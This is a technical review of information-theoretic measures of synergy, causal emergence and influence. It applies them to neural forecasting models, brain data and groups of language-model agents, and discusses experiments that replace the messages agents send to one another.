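In *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, Mingzhe Yang, Shuo Wang and Jiang Zhang present their method mainly as a way to interpret models, including learned ones. It divides the effect of several sources on a target into contributions from single sources and synergy. Ordinary information decomposition also needs a redundant part, which more than one source could supply.

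Imposing the sources independently removes this part. Let R(T) be the redundant information that X and Z give about a target T. The proof splits their redundant information about X, Z and Y together in two ways:

R(X,Z) + R(Y | X,Z) = R(Y) + R(X,Z | Y).

One of the axioms sets R(X,Z) equal to I(X;Z), which is 0 for independent sources. The second term is 0 because X and Z give no further information about Y once both are known. Neither term on the right can be negative, so R(Y) is also 0.

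The proof depends on that axiom. Some definitions of redundancy do not satisfy it and give nonzero redundancy even for independent inputs. For example, a 0 at either input of an AND gate is enough to show that the output is 0.

With no redundancy, the unique effect of a source is simply its own effective information. For sources divided into groups M₁, …, Mₘ, the synergy is

EI(all sources → target) − Σ EI(Mᵢ → target).

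In discrete systems, the synergy among groups is never negative, because it equals the dependence among the groups once the target is known. Dividing a group further adds the synergy inside that group. Suppose the target is (X₁ AND X₂) ⊕ X₃. All three inputs together have an effect of 1 bit. Treating X₂ and X₃ as one group gives a synergy of 0.5 bits between that group and X₁. Separating X₂ from X₃ adds 0.311 bits, for a total synergy of 0.811 bits. The remaining 0.189 bits are the unique effect of X₃.

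Yang, Wang and Zhang tested the measure on six networks of eight binary nodes. The nodes combined their inputs by copying, by a rule like AND, or by parity, which extends exclusive-or to more inputs. A fully connected network of copying nodes had very little effective information or synergy. Adding parity nodes to a sparse network raised both sharply. Synergy was highest in a network made entirely of parity nodes with no separate modules. These results support the measure as a description of known mechanisms, but they don't show whether a model fitted to recordings has the right mechanism.

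For continuous variables, the method must estimate probability densities from samples, and the resulting synergy can be negative. The estimator represents a single source by its value, square and cube, but represents a pair by both values, their squares and their product, with no cubes. It can therefore capture a cubic effect of a single source but partly miss the same effect in the pair, which lowers the estimated synergy.

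### Ozone in Hangzhou

The real-world application uses hourly data from 12 monitoring stations in Hangzhou, China. The model is a small neural network that takes ozone levels, fine particle (PM2.5) levels and eight weather variables from each station, a total of 120 inputs. It predicts both pollutants at every station 12 hours later. The training set has 52,596 samples from 2016 to 2021, and the test set covers 2023.

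On the test set, the model's root-mean-square error was 26.0, compared with 50.6 for a forecast of no change. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.76, compared with 0.20. This baseline is easy to beat because ozone forms in sunlight and a 12-hour forecast often predicts daytime levels from nighttime ones. A forecast based on the same hour of the previous day would be a harder test.

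Yang, Wang and Zhang then calculated effective information within the trained network. A few strong arrows dominated the effects of ozone at one station on later ozone at another, and one station had arrows to at least five others. The strongest arrows from particles to ozone came from a station at an agricultural university in the urban core. Particles and ozone at the same source station also jointly affected ozone elsewhere, but less strongly than the main single-source effects.

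They describe these values as properties of the trained network under imposed inputs, "rather than as direct evidence of physical causal effects in the atmospheric system". Reading them as effects in the atmosphere would require causal sufficiency, but the model leaves out emissions of nitrogen oxides, organic compounds and other pollutants, which influence both ozone and particles. A plume that reaches one station before another could therefore produce an arrow between them, just as the hidden bit does between X and Y. They suggest that the particle arrows may reflect traffic and industry rather than a direct effect of particles on ozone.

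In their introduction, they claim less cautiously that the application identifies "the key factors in the synergistic governance of atmospheric pollution". They decline to interpret these arrows causally, but a city that reduced particles at the university station because of them would be relying on that interpretation.

Interventions can also require the model to extrapolate. Even if each of the 120 inputs could only be high or low, there would be more than 10³⁶ combinations, and the training set contains at most 52,596 of them. Neighbouring stations often have similar weather, so setting their inputs independently often produces combinations unlike any in the record, such as bright sun at one station and darkness at the next.

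### Learning the variables along with the dynamics

NIS+ (Neural Information Squeezer Plus) also learns which variables to use. In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) train an invertible network to compress the recorded state into a few large-scale variables and a second network to predict their next values. Running the first network in reverse turns the prediction back into a detailed state. They train both networks to maximize the effective information of the large-scale dynamics while keeping the error in the detailed prediction below a threshold.

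NIS+ weights each training example in inverse proportion to how often its large-scale state occurs, to imitate an intervention that imposes every state equally often. This fixes the uncertainty about the present state, so maximising effective information means making the present state as recoverable as possible from the next one. Another network learns this backward prediction. The weights correct for rare states, but they can't supply examples of states that never occur or remove the influence of a hidden common cause. Yang, Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that there are no unobserved variables.

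Two simulations tested how well NIS+ extrapolates beyond its training data. In an epidemic model, the training data excluded all examples in which a third or less of the population was still susceptible, while the test data covered the full range. NIS+ made smaller errors than the other networks. In a simulation of 16 flocking birds, its errors grew as the birds started further outside the training area, but they stayed below those of an earlier version that did not maximise effective information. These results are evidence of better extrapolation in systems without hidden common causes.

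NIS+ was also applied to brain scans of 830 people watching the same film clip. Compressing the data to a single large-scale variable gave the largest gain in effective information, and that variable depended mostly on visual areas. But the film drives many brain areas at once, and the model doesn't include it as an input. The learned dynamics may therefore partly describe the order of events in the film, and the result doesn't show what would happen if someone stimulated the visual areas.

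### Testing the model against the real system

The most direct check is to intervene on the real system, keep the results out of the training data, and see whether the model predicts them. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* does this by using spontaneous activity in monkeys' brains to predict the effect of electrical stimulation. When a dataset already contains several interventions, *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) suggests hiding some of them during training.

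If the training data come from a simulator, researchers can repeat the intervention in the simulator. *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025) does this with a neural network trained on the output of a physics-based model of the atmosphere. Warming or cooling the same patches of ocean in both models gave similar patterns of radiation at the top of the atmosphere, but the differences were statistically significant for some patches. This tests whether the network has learned the simulator's responses, which may differ from the real atmosphere's.

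The range of the test interventions also matters. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) compares learned models with a robot simulator restarted from identical states, but imposes only control values within the training range. Success in this test would not show that the models predict equally well when states outside the training range are imposed.

The choice of score can also hide a failure. *DoTime* (2026) compares two models of equal capacity on simulated time series, one given observational data and the other interventional data. In the back-door case, the typical size of their errors was similar, but the model given observational data found the correct direction of an effect 63% of the time, compared with 78% for the model given interventional data.

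A small amount of real randomisation can identify which variables an action affects. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) gave a simulated robot decoy variables that imitated the real ones but did not respond to actions. They then replaced the robot's actions with random ones and tested which observed variables behaved differently. In the hardest version of a running task, an agent trained on the variables selected this way scored 436, compared with 472 for the correct set and 33 for variables selected by mutual information.

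When nobody can intervene, a natural experiment may help if an outside event changes the source for reasons unrelated to the hidden causes. For example, the sudden closure of a factory in Hangzhou would let researchers test the model's forecasts under changed emissions. But the closure would alter several pollutants at once, so it could not confirm a causal arrow from particles alone.

*Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes, 2025) imposed 109 patches of warmer or cooler ocean in a neural network trained on a reconstruction of past weather. The resulting sensitivity map broadly resembled those of physics-based models, but combining it with historical ocean temperatures did not give the expected downward trend in radiation. The cause is uncertain, partly because the training data also misrepresent the trend in the Earth's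 energy balance.

An analyst can also check how strong a hidden variable would have to be to explain the result. Suppose Y's next value matches X's present one 75% of the time, so a fitted model gives an effective information of 0.19 bits. The same value would arise with no effect of X on Y if X and then Y each copied a hidden fair bit correctly about 85% of the time. If each copied it correctly only 75% of the time, X and Y would match in 62.5% of cases, and the fitted value would be 0.05 bits. An analyst who could rule out any hidden bit copied more accurately than 75% would therefore have grounds to believe that X has some effect on Y.

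Part of this check needs no new measurements for Hangzhou, because the dataset already includes estimates of the omitted emissions. Refitting the model with them would show which arrows persist. However, emission inventories usually have a coarser time resolution than the hourly pollution records. The dataset's hourly emission values come from dividing up those coarser figures, so a burst of emissions lasting a few hours could go unrecorded and still link two stations.

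## Emergence and coordination measured from recorded behaviour

The measures so far mostly concern how one part of a system affects another. Researchers who study flocks, brains and teams of software agents often ask about the whole group, and call it emergent if it has a property that its members lack individually. Two theories, both called causal emergence, define this idea in bits. One, from Hoel and his colleagues, compares the effective information of detailed and coarse descriptions. The other can be applied to ordinary recordings, and researchers have used it on groups of language-model agents.

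### Redundancy and synergy

The second theory builds on the partial information decomposition from an earlier section, which splits information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Mediano and colleagues illustrate the decomposition with a person's two eyes. Information that remains when either eye closes, such as colour, is redundant. The extra information about depth from using both eyes is synergistic.

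For two sources, ordinary mutual information gives only three equations for the four parts R, U₁, U₂ and S, so one part needs a separate definition. A common choice is to set the redundancy R to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that some of the properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible with each other.

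The common choice of R can produce synergy where most people would see none. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins and the target is the pair of results. Each coin gives 1 bit about the pair, and both together give 2 bits, so each bit seems unique to one coin. But that choice sets R to 1 bit, which leaves no unique information and makes the synergy 1 bit.

The decomposition has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four, so researchers who study larger groups usually calculate only a few terms or use a shortcut.

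### A feature that predicts more than any part

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) defines causal emergence for a feature V calculated from a system's present state, such as the centre of a flock. V is causally emergent if it gives information about the system's future that no single part gives alone. The general version replaces single parts with groups of up to k parts. V cannot add any information to the full present state, because that state determines V.

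They prove that a system has such a feature if and only if its parts give synergistic information about their joint future. The amount of this synergy is the system's emergence capacity, and an analyst can calculate it without choosing V. For an analyst who already has a candidate V, they offer a simpler test:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁), with the sum over all parts i.

A positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence in their sense for any definition of redundancy in a broad class, but a zero or negative value is inconclusive.

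One of their examples has two binary parts. Let V be the parity of the state, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd. At each step the parity stays the same with probability 0.9, and the state is otherwise random. The present parity therefore gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the next parity. Either part alone gives 0 bits because it doesn't reveal the present parity, so Ψ is 0.53 bits.

Rosas and colleagues also simulated flocks of ten birds, with the flock's centre as V. Ψ was positive when the birds avoided one another moderately. When they didn't avoid one another at all, the centre was easy to predict from its own past, but Ψ was negative because every bird also predicted the centre. The formula subtracts each bird's contribution separately, so information that all ten birds share is subtracted ten times.

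*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the repeated subtraction of information that the parts share. Suppose ten parts preserve their joint parity without error, and each also holds a copy of one random bit that never changes. If V consists of the parity and the shared bit, it carries 2 bits of information about its own future. Each part carries 1 bit about that future, so Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8 bits. The first correction adds back the information shared by all ten parts nine times, because the formula subtracted it ten times instead of once. The result is 1 bit, which is the parity.

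### Emergence without interaction

A positive Ψ does not require the parts to affect one another. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and leaves them on a table, and V is the number of heads. Over many repetitions, V has an entropy of 1.5 bits and predicts its own next value perfectly. Knowing one coin reduces the uncertainty about V from 1.5 bits to 1 bit, so each coin gives 0.5 bits. Hence

Ψ = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

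The coins satisfy the criterion because neither reveals the total by itself. They certainly don't cooperate.

A hidden cause can produce a positive Ψ even if the recorded parts affect nothing. Suppose a hidden bit keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each step, and an outside source sets both parts of the parity system at each step to random values whose parity matches that bit. The recorded states have the same probabilities as before, so Ψ is again 0.53 bits. An experimenter who sets the parts to an odd combination in the original system will find an odd one at the next step with probability 0.9, but in the new system this choice has no effect on the next step. Ψ calculated from imposed states is therefore still 0.53 bits in the original system but 0 in the new one.

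### The dispute over the word "causal"

The measures proposed by Rosas and colleagues depend only on the joint distribution of present and later states, which can come from passive observation or from intervention. They write that the mathematics applies to both cases but the interpretation differs. For observational data, they understand causality in Granger's sense, as predictive ability. Mediano and colleagues defend the same position, with the conditions for an interventional reading described earlier.

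This position is consistent, and it handles the two parity systems correctly. They have the same predictive structure, so they share the observational value, and their interventional values differ as they should. The difficulty is that the theory's term for unique information from V about a single part's future is "downward causation", even when the data are purely observational. A reader could easily take such a result to mean that changing the whole would change the part. Rosas and colleagues assume that the analyst observes the full system, and leave the effect of unobserved variables to future work.

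Hoel objects to the use of mutual information itself, arguing that causation by definition does not depend simply on the distribution of the data. His example is the ring of copying gates mentioned earlier. Three such gates work the same way whatever their starting state, but the mutual information between successive states depends on how often each starting state occurs. It is 3 bits if all eight starting states are equally common, 1 bit if only 000 and 111 occur, equally often, and 0 bits if the gates always start at 000.

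The objection applies to Ψ. If the parity system never makes an error, its parity stays constant throughout a run, so a single long record gives Ψ = 0, whereas many runs of the same mechanism from random starting states give Ψ = 1 bit.

Hoel's alternative begins with the sufficiency and necessity of a cause c for its effect e. Sufficiency is the probability of e given c, and necessity is 1 minus the probability of e when another possible cause occurs instead. In the copying ring, each state is fully sufficient and fully necessary for the next. For a whole system, he also scores each description by its determinism minus its degeneracy.

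He then merges states step by step, keeping only coarse descriptions that predict the same behaviour as the detailed one. The system's causal emergence is the total rise in the score, and its emergent complexity is how evenly the gains are spread over the steps.

One of his test systems has eight states in two groups of four, and each state leads to every state in its own group with equal probability. The next state then has 2 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 3, so the score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. If an analyst merges each group into one state, each merged state always leads to itself, so the score rises to 1 and the causal emergence is the difference, 0.67. Under Hoel's earlier theory, there is no causal emergence, because the effective information is 1 bit in both descriptions.

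Hoel considers this an improvement, but the score in this example rises only because the coarse description has fewer states. The score is effective information divided by log₂ n, the largest value effective information can have with n states. Effective information is 1 bit in both descriptions, which is a third of the maximum for eight states and all of it for two. A critic could reasonably say that the coarse description is more economical but no more causal.

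The score is also a mutual information divided by a constant, so the disagreement is mainly about which states to count and how often. Hoel recommends imposing every state equally often, although his new theory no longer needs this to detect causal emergence. Rosas and colleagues object that equal frequencies may count transitions the system never makes, and that Hoel's earlier theory requires exact transition probabilities, which researchers rarely have. Their own measure can be applied to recordings of a flock or brain, whereas Hoel's usually cannot. *Emergence* (2025), a review, adds that Hoel's earlier theory requires choosing beforehand how to merge the states. Hoel's objection still holds, however, for questions about what a mechanism would do.

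Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, applies the decomposition to a different quantity, the largest change in a target's average that setting the sources can produce. He holds that a causal measure should not be obtainable from the joint distribution alone. For the exclusive-or of two fair coins, setting one coin does not change the output's average, while setting both can move the output from 0 to 1, so the whole effect is synergistic. If each input is instead 1 nine times in ten, setting either one can change the average by 0.8, so 0.8 is redundant and only 0.2 is synergistic. As with effective information, the division depends on the other input's distribution.

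### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied the theory of Rosas and colleagues to groups of language-model agents. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents know their own past guesses, but not the others' guesses or how many others there are.

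If all ten agents followed the same fixed rule, they would always make the same guess, so their total would be a multiple of ten. To reach a target that is not a multiple of ten, some agents have to behave differently from the rest.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
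- The persona prompt adds a description of an invented person for each agent to play.
- The theory-of-mind prompt includes the personas and also tells agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them.

For most calculations he reduced each agent's guesses to two values, high and low, and used the group's error (the total minus the target) as V. He calculated Ψ and the emergence capacity, which he took as the median, over all 45 pairs of agents, of each pair's synergy about its own joint next guesses. Two further measures use groups of three agents. I₃ is the information that the three agents' present guesses give about the group's next error, and G₃ is I₃ minus the information from the most informative pair among them.

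Small samples inflate such measures, so Riedl compared them with values from shuffled records. One shuffle exchanges guesses between agents within each round, which keeps the group's total the same but breaks the link between an agent and its role. The other cuts the record into blocks of two rounds and puts the blocks in random order, keeping all the agents' guesses from the same round together.

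The table gives the main results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real excess over the shuffled records.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ above its shuffled value | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| I₃ above its shuffled value | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

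The theory-of-mind groups have the weakest evidence of synergy, but they are the only ones in which the agents' guesses clearly predict the group's next error. G₃ was around 0 in these groups, so a third agent added little to the best pair. Riedl concludes that their stability comes from alignment between pairs, which makes the agents' information largely redundant. The most coordinated groups in this experiment were therefore not the most emergent. The prompts did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups found the target.

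The evidence is stronger for the groups together than for any single group. Ψ was significant at the 5% level in only 3.5% of groups, fewer than chance alone would produce. The small p-values for Ψ in the table come from testing together all the groups given the same prompt.

The choice of baseline also changes which prompts appear to produce synergy. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories and removed a linear trend over time, the emergence capacity was significant for the plain and persona prompts but not for theory of mind (p = 0.99). When he instead subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that search by a fixed rule, it was significant only for the theory-of-mind groups (p = 0.025). He regards the second baseline as stricter.

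Riedl also tested whether synergy helps groups succeed. Neither synergy nor redundancy, measured over the first ten rounds, predicted success alone, but their combination did (p = 0.014). Ten rounds contain only nine transitions, from which the analysis must estimate the frequencies of sixteen combinations for each pair of agents. Riedl also did not assign synergy or redundancy at random, so a lucky spread of first guesses, for example, could raise both the measures and the chance of success.

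### Results with other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table gives the share of groups that found the target and, in brackets, the share in which agents differed significantly in how they guessed.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% (86%) | 14% (92%) | 5.5% (80%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% (68%) | 59% (77%) | 61% (86%) |
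| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% (64%) | 75% (77%) | 71% (86%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% (89%) | 71% (94%) | 58% (97%) |

Groups of the smallest model mostly swung between totals that were too high and too low, even though the agents in most of these groups differed from one another, so such differences alone are evidently not enough for success. Personas raised the success rate for all three larger models, but the theory-of-mind instruction raised it further only for Llama 70B.

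The evidence of emergence also varied by model and prompt. Qwen3 groups had significant emergence capacity under all three prompts. Gemini groups had it under the plain and theory-of-mind prompts, and groups of either Llama model had it only with personas. Llama 70B passed the Ψ test under every prompt, while Gemini passed it under the two prompts with personas.

Qwen3, the one reasoning model, often got stuck. An agent would work out that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, then go back over the instructions without accounting for the other agents' changed guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it, so the Qwen3 prompts differed slightly from those for the other models. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and the results may not hold for current ones.

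### What a shuffled record leaves out

Shuffling a record rearranges numbers that the agents have already produced. It can show whether the measured result depends on the original arrangement, but not how the agents would have responded to a different history, because the agents are not run again.

Unrelated agents can pass such a test. Suppose two agents ignore the feedback and each other, and each repeats its previous choice of high or low with probability 0.9. Each agent's present choice gives 0.53 bits about the pair's next choices, and both together give 1.06 bits. As with the two coins, under the minimum rule 0.53 bits count as redundant and 0.53 as synergistic. The definition Riedl uses in his main analysis gives the same result.

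Shuffling blocks of two rounds destroys half the transitions between successive rounds. In a long record this lowers the synergy to about 0.14 bits, so the original value is clearly higher. The excess comes entirely from each agent's own persistence. Detrending would not help, because this example has no trend over time.

Shifting each agent's whole series by a different number of rounds would preserve that persistence, and the two unrelated agents would no longer stand out. Riedl's main text describes such a time-shift comparison, but the procedure in his appendix moves all the agents' rounds together. His simulated searchers are a better safeguard, although they represent only one way of responding to feedback without coordination.

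Even if a comparison preserved each agent's own habits, common feedback could still explain the coordination. When the total is too high, most agents lower their next guess, and when it is too low, most raise it. Ten agents who received the same fixed list of feedback messages would therefore move together even if none of their guesses affected anything.

### Which agent influenced which

Riedl assigned the prompts at random, which supports the causal claim that the theory-of-mind instruction changed how groups behaved. The theory-of-mind and persona prompts both use personas, so comparing them isolates the instruction. But the instruction includes a statement that other agents may be guessing higher or lower, so some of the role differences may come from agents following that suggestion. Games also end when a group succeeds, so the groups' records differ in length. When Riedl used only the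 first ten rounds, Ψ was significant only for the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.028).

We can't tell from random prompts which agent influenced which. Agents can affect one another only through the feedback, which depends on all ten guesses and reaches all ten agents, so it is also a common cause of everything they do next. Riedl writes that he does not claim causal direction beyond the order of events.

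Suppose the target is 250 and the total is 262, with agent A guessing 30 and agent B guessing 5. If A had guessed 10, the total would have been 242, and everyone would have read "too low" instead of "too high". Even if B had guessed 0, the total would have been 257, still too high. A different guess by A could therefore have changed every other agent's next move, while no guess by B could have done so in this round.

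Transfer entropy cannot make this distinction. An agent's next guess depends only on its prompt, its own past guesses, the feedback and randomness in the model's output. Once an analyst conditions on these, another agent's guess adds no information about the next guess, so the conditional transfer entropy from A is 0 even though A decided the feedback. If the analyst does not condition on the feedback, the transfer entropy from B can be positive, because B's guesses reflect the same earlier feedback that the other agents read.

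Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, class transfer entropy among "causal measures" and hope that it will identify leaders and followers in groups of agents. In this game it could not. But they also point out that researchers can replay the interactions of artificial agents and change them, which is rarely possible with people. For Riedl's game, the experiment would run as follows:

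1. Stop a game after the agents have guessed in some round, and save every agent's history.
2. Replace one agent's guess with a value chosen at random, leaving the other nine as they are.
3. Calculate the new total and send the resulting feedback to everyone.
4. Let the agents make their next guesses, and repeat from the saved point many times with different replacement values.
5. Measure how the distribution of each other agent's next guess depends on the replacement.

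The repetitions are necessary because the agents' answers vary even when their prompts are identical. In the example, if a fair coin toss decided whether A's guess was replaced with 10 or 30, the toss would completely determine the feedback, so it could share up to 1 bit of information with another agent's next guess. The same experiment on B would give 0 bits. Averaging over many rounds and games would measure how much influence each agent usually has.

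Riedl and Rosas place claims about emergence on a ladder that runs from detection and localisation, through causal identification, to control and prediction. They describe work on the internals of language models that went beyond detection. Researchers ranked attention heads, components that combine information from different positions in a text, by their synergy with other heads, then disabled some of them. Performance on complex tasks fell more when they disabled synergistic heads than when they disabled redundant ones. The corresponding test for a group of agents would be to replace a guess, or a message if the agents talk to one another.

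To follow the effect beyond the next round, the experimenter also has to decide whether the altered agent's history shows the replacement guess or the original. Showing the replacement may change the agent's later guesses, because the history then includes a choice it didn't make. If the original is kept, the feedback may seem inconsistent with it, which is the kind of confusion that left the Qwen3 agents stuck.

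## Changing the messages between agents to test influence

To test whether a message influences its receiver, an experimenter can replace the message, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the receiver acts differently. Recordings alone are not enough to show influence, because sender and receiver often respond to the same task. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. The sender works out the right one and reports it, and the receiver works it out independently and acts on it. The message and the action then always agree, even if the receiver never reads the message.

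### Signalling and listening

Researchers first met this problem in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards which actions to take. In studies of emergent communication, these programs can also send symbols that have no meaning at first, and they may learn to use them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what another agent does. Most of the measures it reviews detect only signalling. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that a receiver may ignore even very informative messages.

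Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on matrix games, in which each agent's payoff depends on both agents' actions. The payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents saw the payoffs, and each sent a symbol before acting. Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. The table gives speaker consistency in nats for games with two, four and eight actions.

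| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive as sent | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver gets a random symbol instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The agents' messages seem to announce their intended actions just as clearly when no other agent receives them. This happens because the same internal layers of the network produce both the action and the message, so even an untrained message output reflects the planned action. Using separate networks for actions and messages removes at least three quarters of the effect.

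Lowe and colleagues measured listening by imposing every possible message in each of 1,000 test games, weighting each message by how often the sender would use it in that game, and calculating the mutual information between the imposed message and the receiver's action. In the two-action games, this value averaged 1.408, and its lowest possible value was 1.386, the natural logarithm of the four available messages' count. The formula they print would instead have a minimum of 0. Only the excess above 1.386 indicates influence, and in 89% of games the value was within 2% of that minimum.

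Correlating the message with the receiver's action would not have been a reliable substitute for changing the message. In an example from the same paper, the sender truthfully announces its action and the receiver chooses the best reply. With random payoffs, each action is equally often the best reply to any given message, so across games the message and the reply have no mutual information, although the receiver relies on the message every time. The effects cancel as they do in an exclusive-or of two fair coins. A positive correlation could also arise without any listening, because both agents in these games see the same payoffs. Lowe and colleagues nevertheless list such a correlation as sufficient evidence of listening.

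In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents to gather apples in two simulated worlds and gave a sender extra reward when its message changed another agent's action probabilities. They measured this change by comparing the receiver's probabilities given the actual message with their average over the messages the sender might have sent instead. They held fixed what the receiver saw and its internal memory, because earlier events could otherwise affect both message and action. Because they had access to the receiver's network, they could calculate its response even to messages that never occurred in that situation, so they did not need positivity in the record.

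Influence was rare, exceeding an agent's own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, and messages shared much information with receivers' next actions only when influence was at least average. A correlation over the whole record can therefore miss real influence. Jaques and colleagues also found that agents who were more open to influence received more reward, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34 in the two worlds, and took this as a sign that the messages were useful. This evidence is weaker than the rest of their analysis because it compares agents trained with different settings, some of which may make agents both more open to influence and better at gathering apples.

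### What each replacement tests

With language-model agents, an experimenter can replace a message and rerun the receiver from a saved point, as in the experiment outlined for Riedl's guessing game, which replaces a guess instead. The experimenter then compares the receiver's answers, or the probabilities it gives them, with the original message and with the replacement, and the conclusion depends on which replacement was chosen.

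| Replacement | What the comparison tests | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Whether receiving a message matters at all | The input is also shorter and has a different format |
| Zeros or random numbers | Whether the receiver responds to the channel | The receiver may fail because the input is unlike any in its training |
| Neutral text of equal length | Whether the effect needs relevant content | Irrelevant text may distract the receiver |
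| A message from another case | Whether content about this case matters | The message may suggest a wrong answer |
| The original with one fact altered | Whether the receiver uses that fact | The new fact may contradict the rest of the message |
| A message the receiver wrote itself | Whether a second agent adds anything | The two messages may have taken different amounts of computation |

Lowe and colleagues warned about the first two rows in 2019. A neural network that has always received messages may perform badly when zeros replace them, even if the messages never contained anything useful. To find out how much a channel helps, they recommend training agents from scratch with and without it.

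*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of agent safety, changes messages in several ways. From each of 959 saved points, it runs the receiver with the original message, no message, neutral text with the same number of words, a different sender's label, and the original message delivered only after the receiver has committed to its action. Late delivery is a useful check because the message can't affect an action that has already happened. *LatBridge* (2026) replaces between 10% and 100% of a message with material from another case, matched for type of task, length and numerical magnitude. It also reports that a completely mismatched message and no message can have different effects, so one can't be used as a substitute for the other.

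A changed answer doesn't by itself show that the receiver used the message's content. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a receiver inputs that contained nothing about the answer, either the same question with its options reordered or a message written for another question. They measured the gain for an ideal selector, which picks the right answer whenever any version of the input produces it. After they matched the number of changed answers, the uninformative inputs gave this selector a median of 76% of the gain it obtained from real messages. Any disturbance that changes enough answers will correct some wrong ones, and the selector keeps only those changes.

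A message's influence also depends on the evidence the receiver already has. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) therefore independently varies whether the receiver has its own evidence and whether it sees the message. It counts a receiver as having substituted a peer's answer for its own only if the receiver answers correctly without the message but gives the peer's specific wrong answer with it. Agreement in a transcript could not establish this substitution. The size of any measured effect also depends on which replacement messages the experimenter uses and how often, just as effective information depends on the frequencies of the imposed states.

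### Messages made of internal numbers

Some systems let language models exchange internal numbers instead of text. The message is often a key-value cache, the numbers a model stores about text it has already processed. People can't read such a message, so replacing it is one of the few ways to learn whether the receiver uses its content.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, audited LatentMAS, a system of this kind, using two sizes of the Qwen3 model. They compared the original message with no message and with messages that the sender had produced for other questions of similar length. The overall effect on accuracy then splits exactly:

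original − none = (other question's − none) + (original − other question's).

The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the value of content about the current question. The table gives the results in percentage points for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Model and test | Overall effect | Any such message | Content about this question |
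|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, the channel has two opposing effects on the smaller model that nearly cancel, so its accuracy barely changes. On MATH-500, more than half of the smaller model's gain, and most of the larger model's, would have occurred with a message about a different problem. The samples were small (40 to 100 questions per row), and the content effect in the last row is not distinguishable from zero.

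Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a message to itself with the same amount of computation. For the smaller model on GSM8K, the sender's message was no better than the receiver's own, and estimated accuracy was 2 points lower with the sender's message. Content about the question can therefore help even when a separate agent adds nothing.

A second audit, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), varied whether the receiver needed the message. In one test, only the sender saw four pairs of invented words, and the receiver had to answer a multiple-choice question about them. With the original cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from word pairs that could not answer the question, it was right 23–25% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. When the cache came from another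 case, 64% of the model's answers matched the correct answer for that case. These results show that the receiver used the content of the cache.

The results were very different on standard tests that the receiver could attempt alone. For three sizes of Qwen3, the effect of content about the question was within 2.8 points of zero on both GSM8K and a set of science questions. On MedQA, a medical test, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4 points. Someone who tried only the replacement with zeros could have attributed the whole drop to losing the transmitted content.

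The two audits' results conflict on GSM8K, where Zhang and Emu's estimate of 5.17 points lies outside the 2.8-point bound. Cheng and colleagues' estimate is more precise because they used 500 questions and five runs, while Zhang and Emu used 100 questions and three runs. But Cheng and colleagues took their questions from GSM8K's training set, and a receiver that has memorised some of the answers has less to gain from a message.

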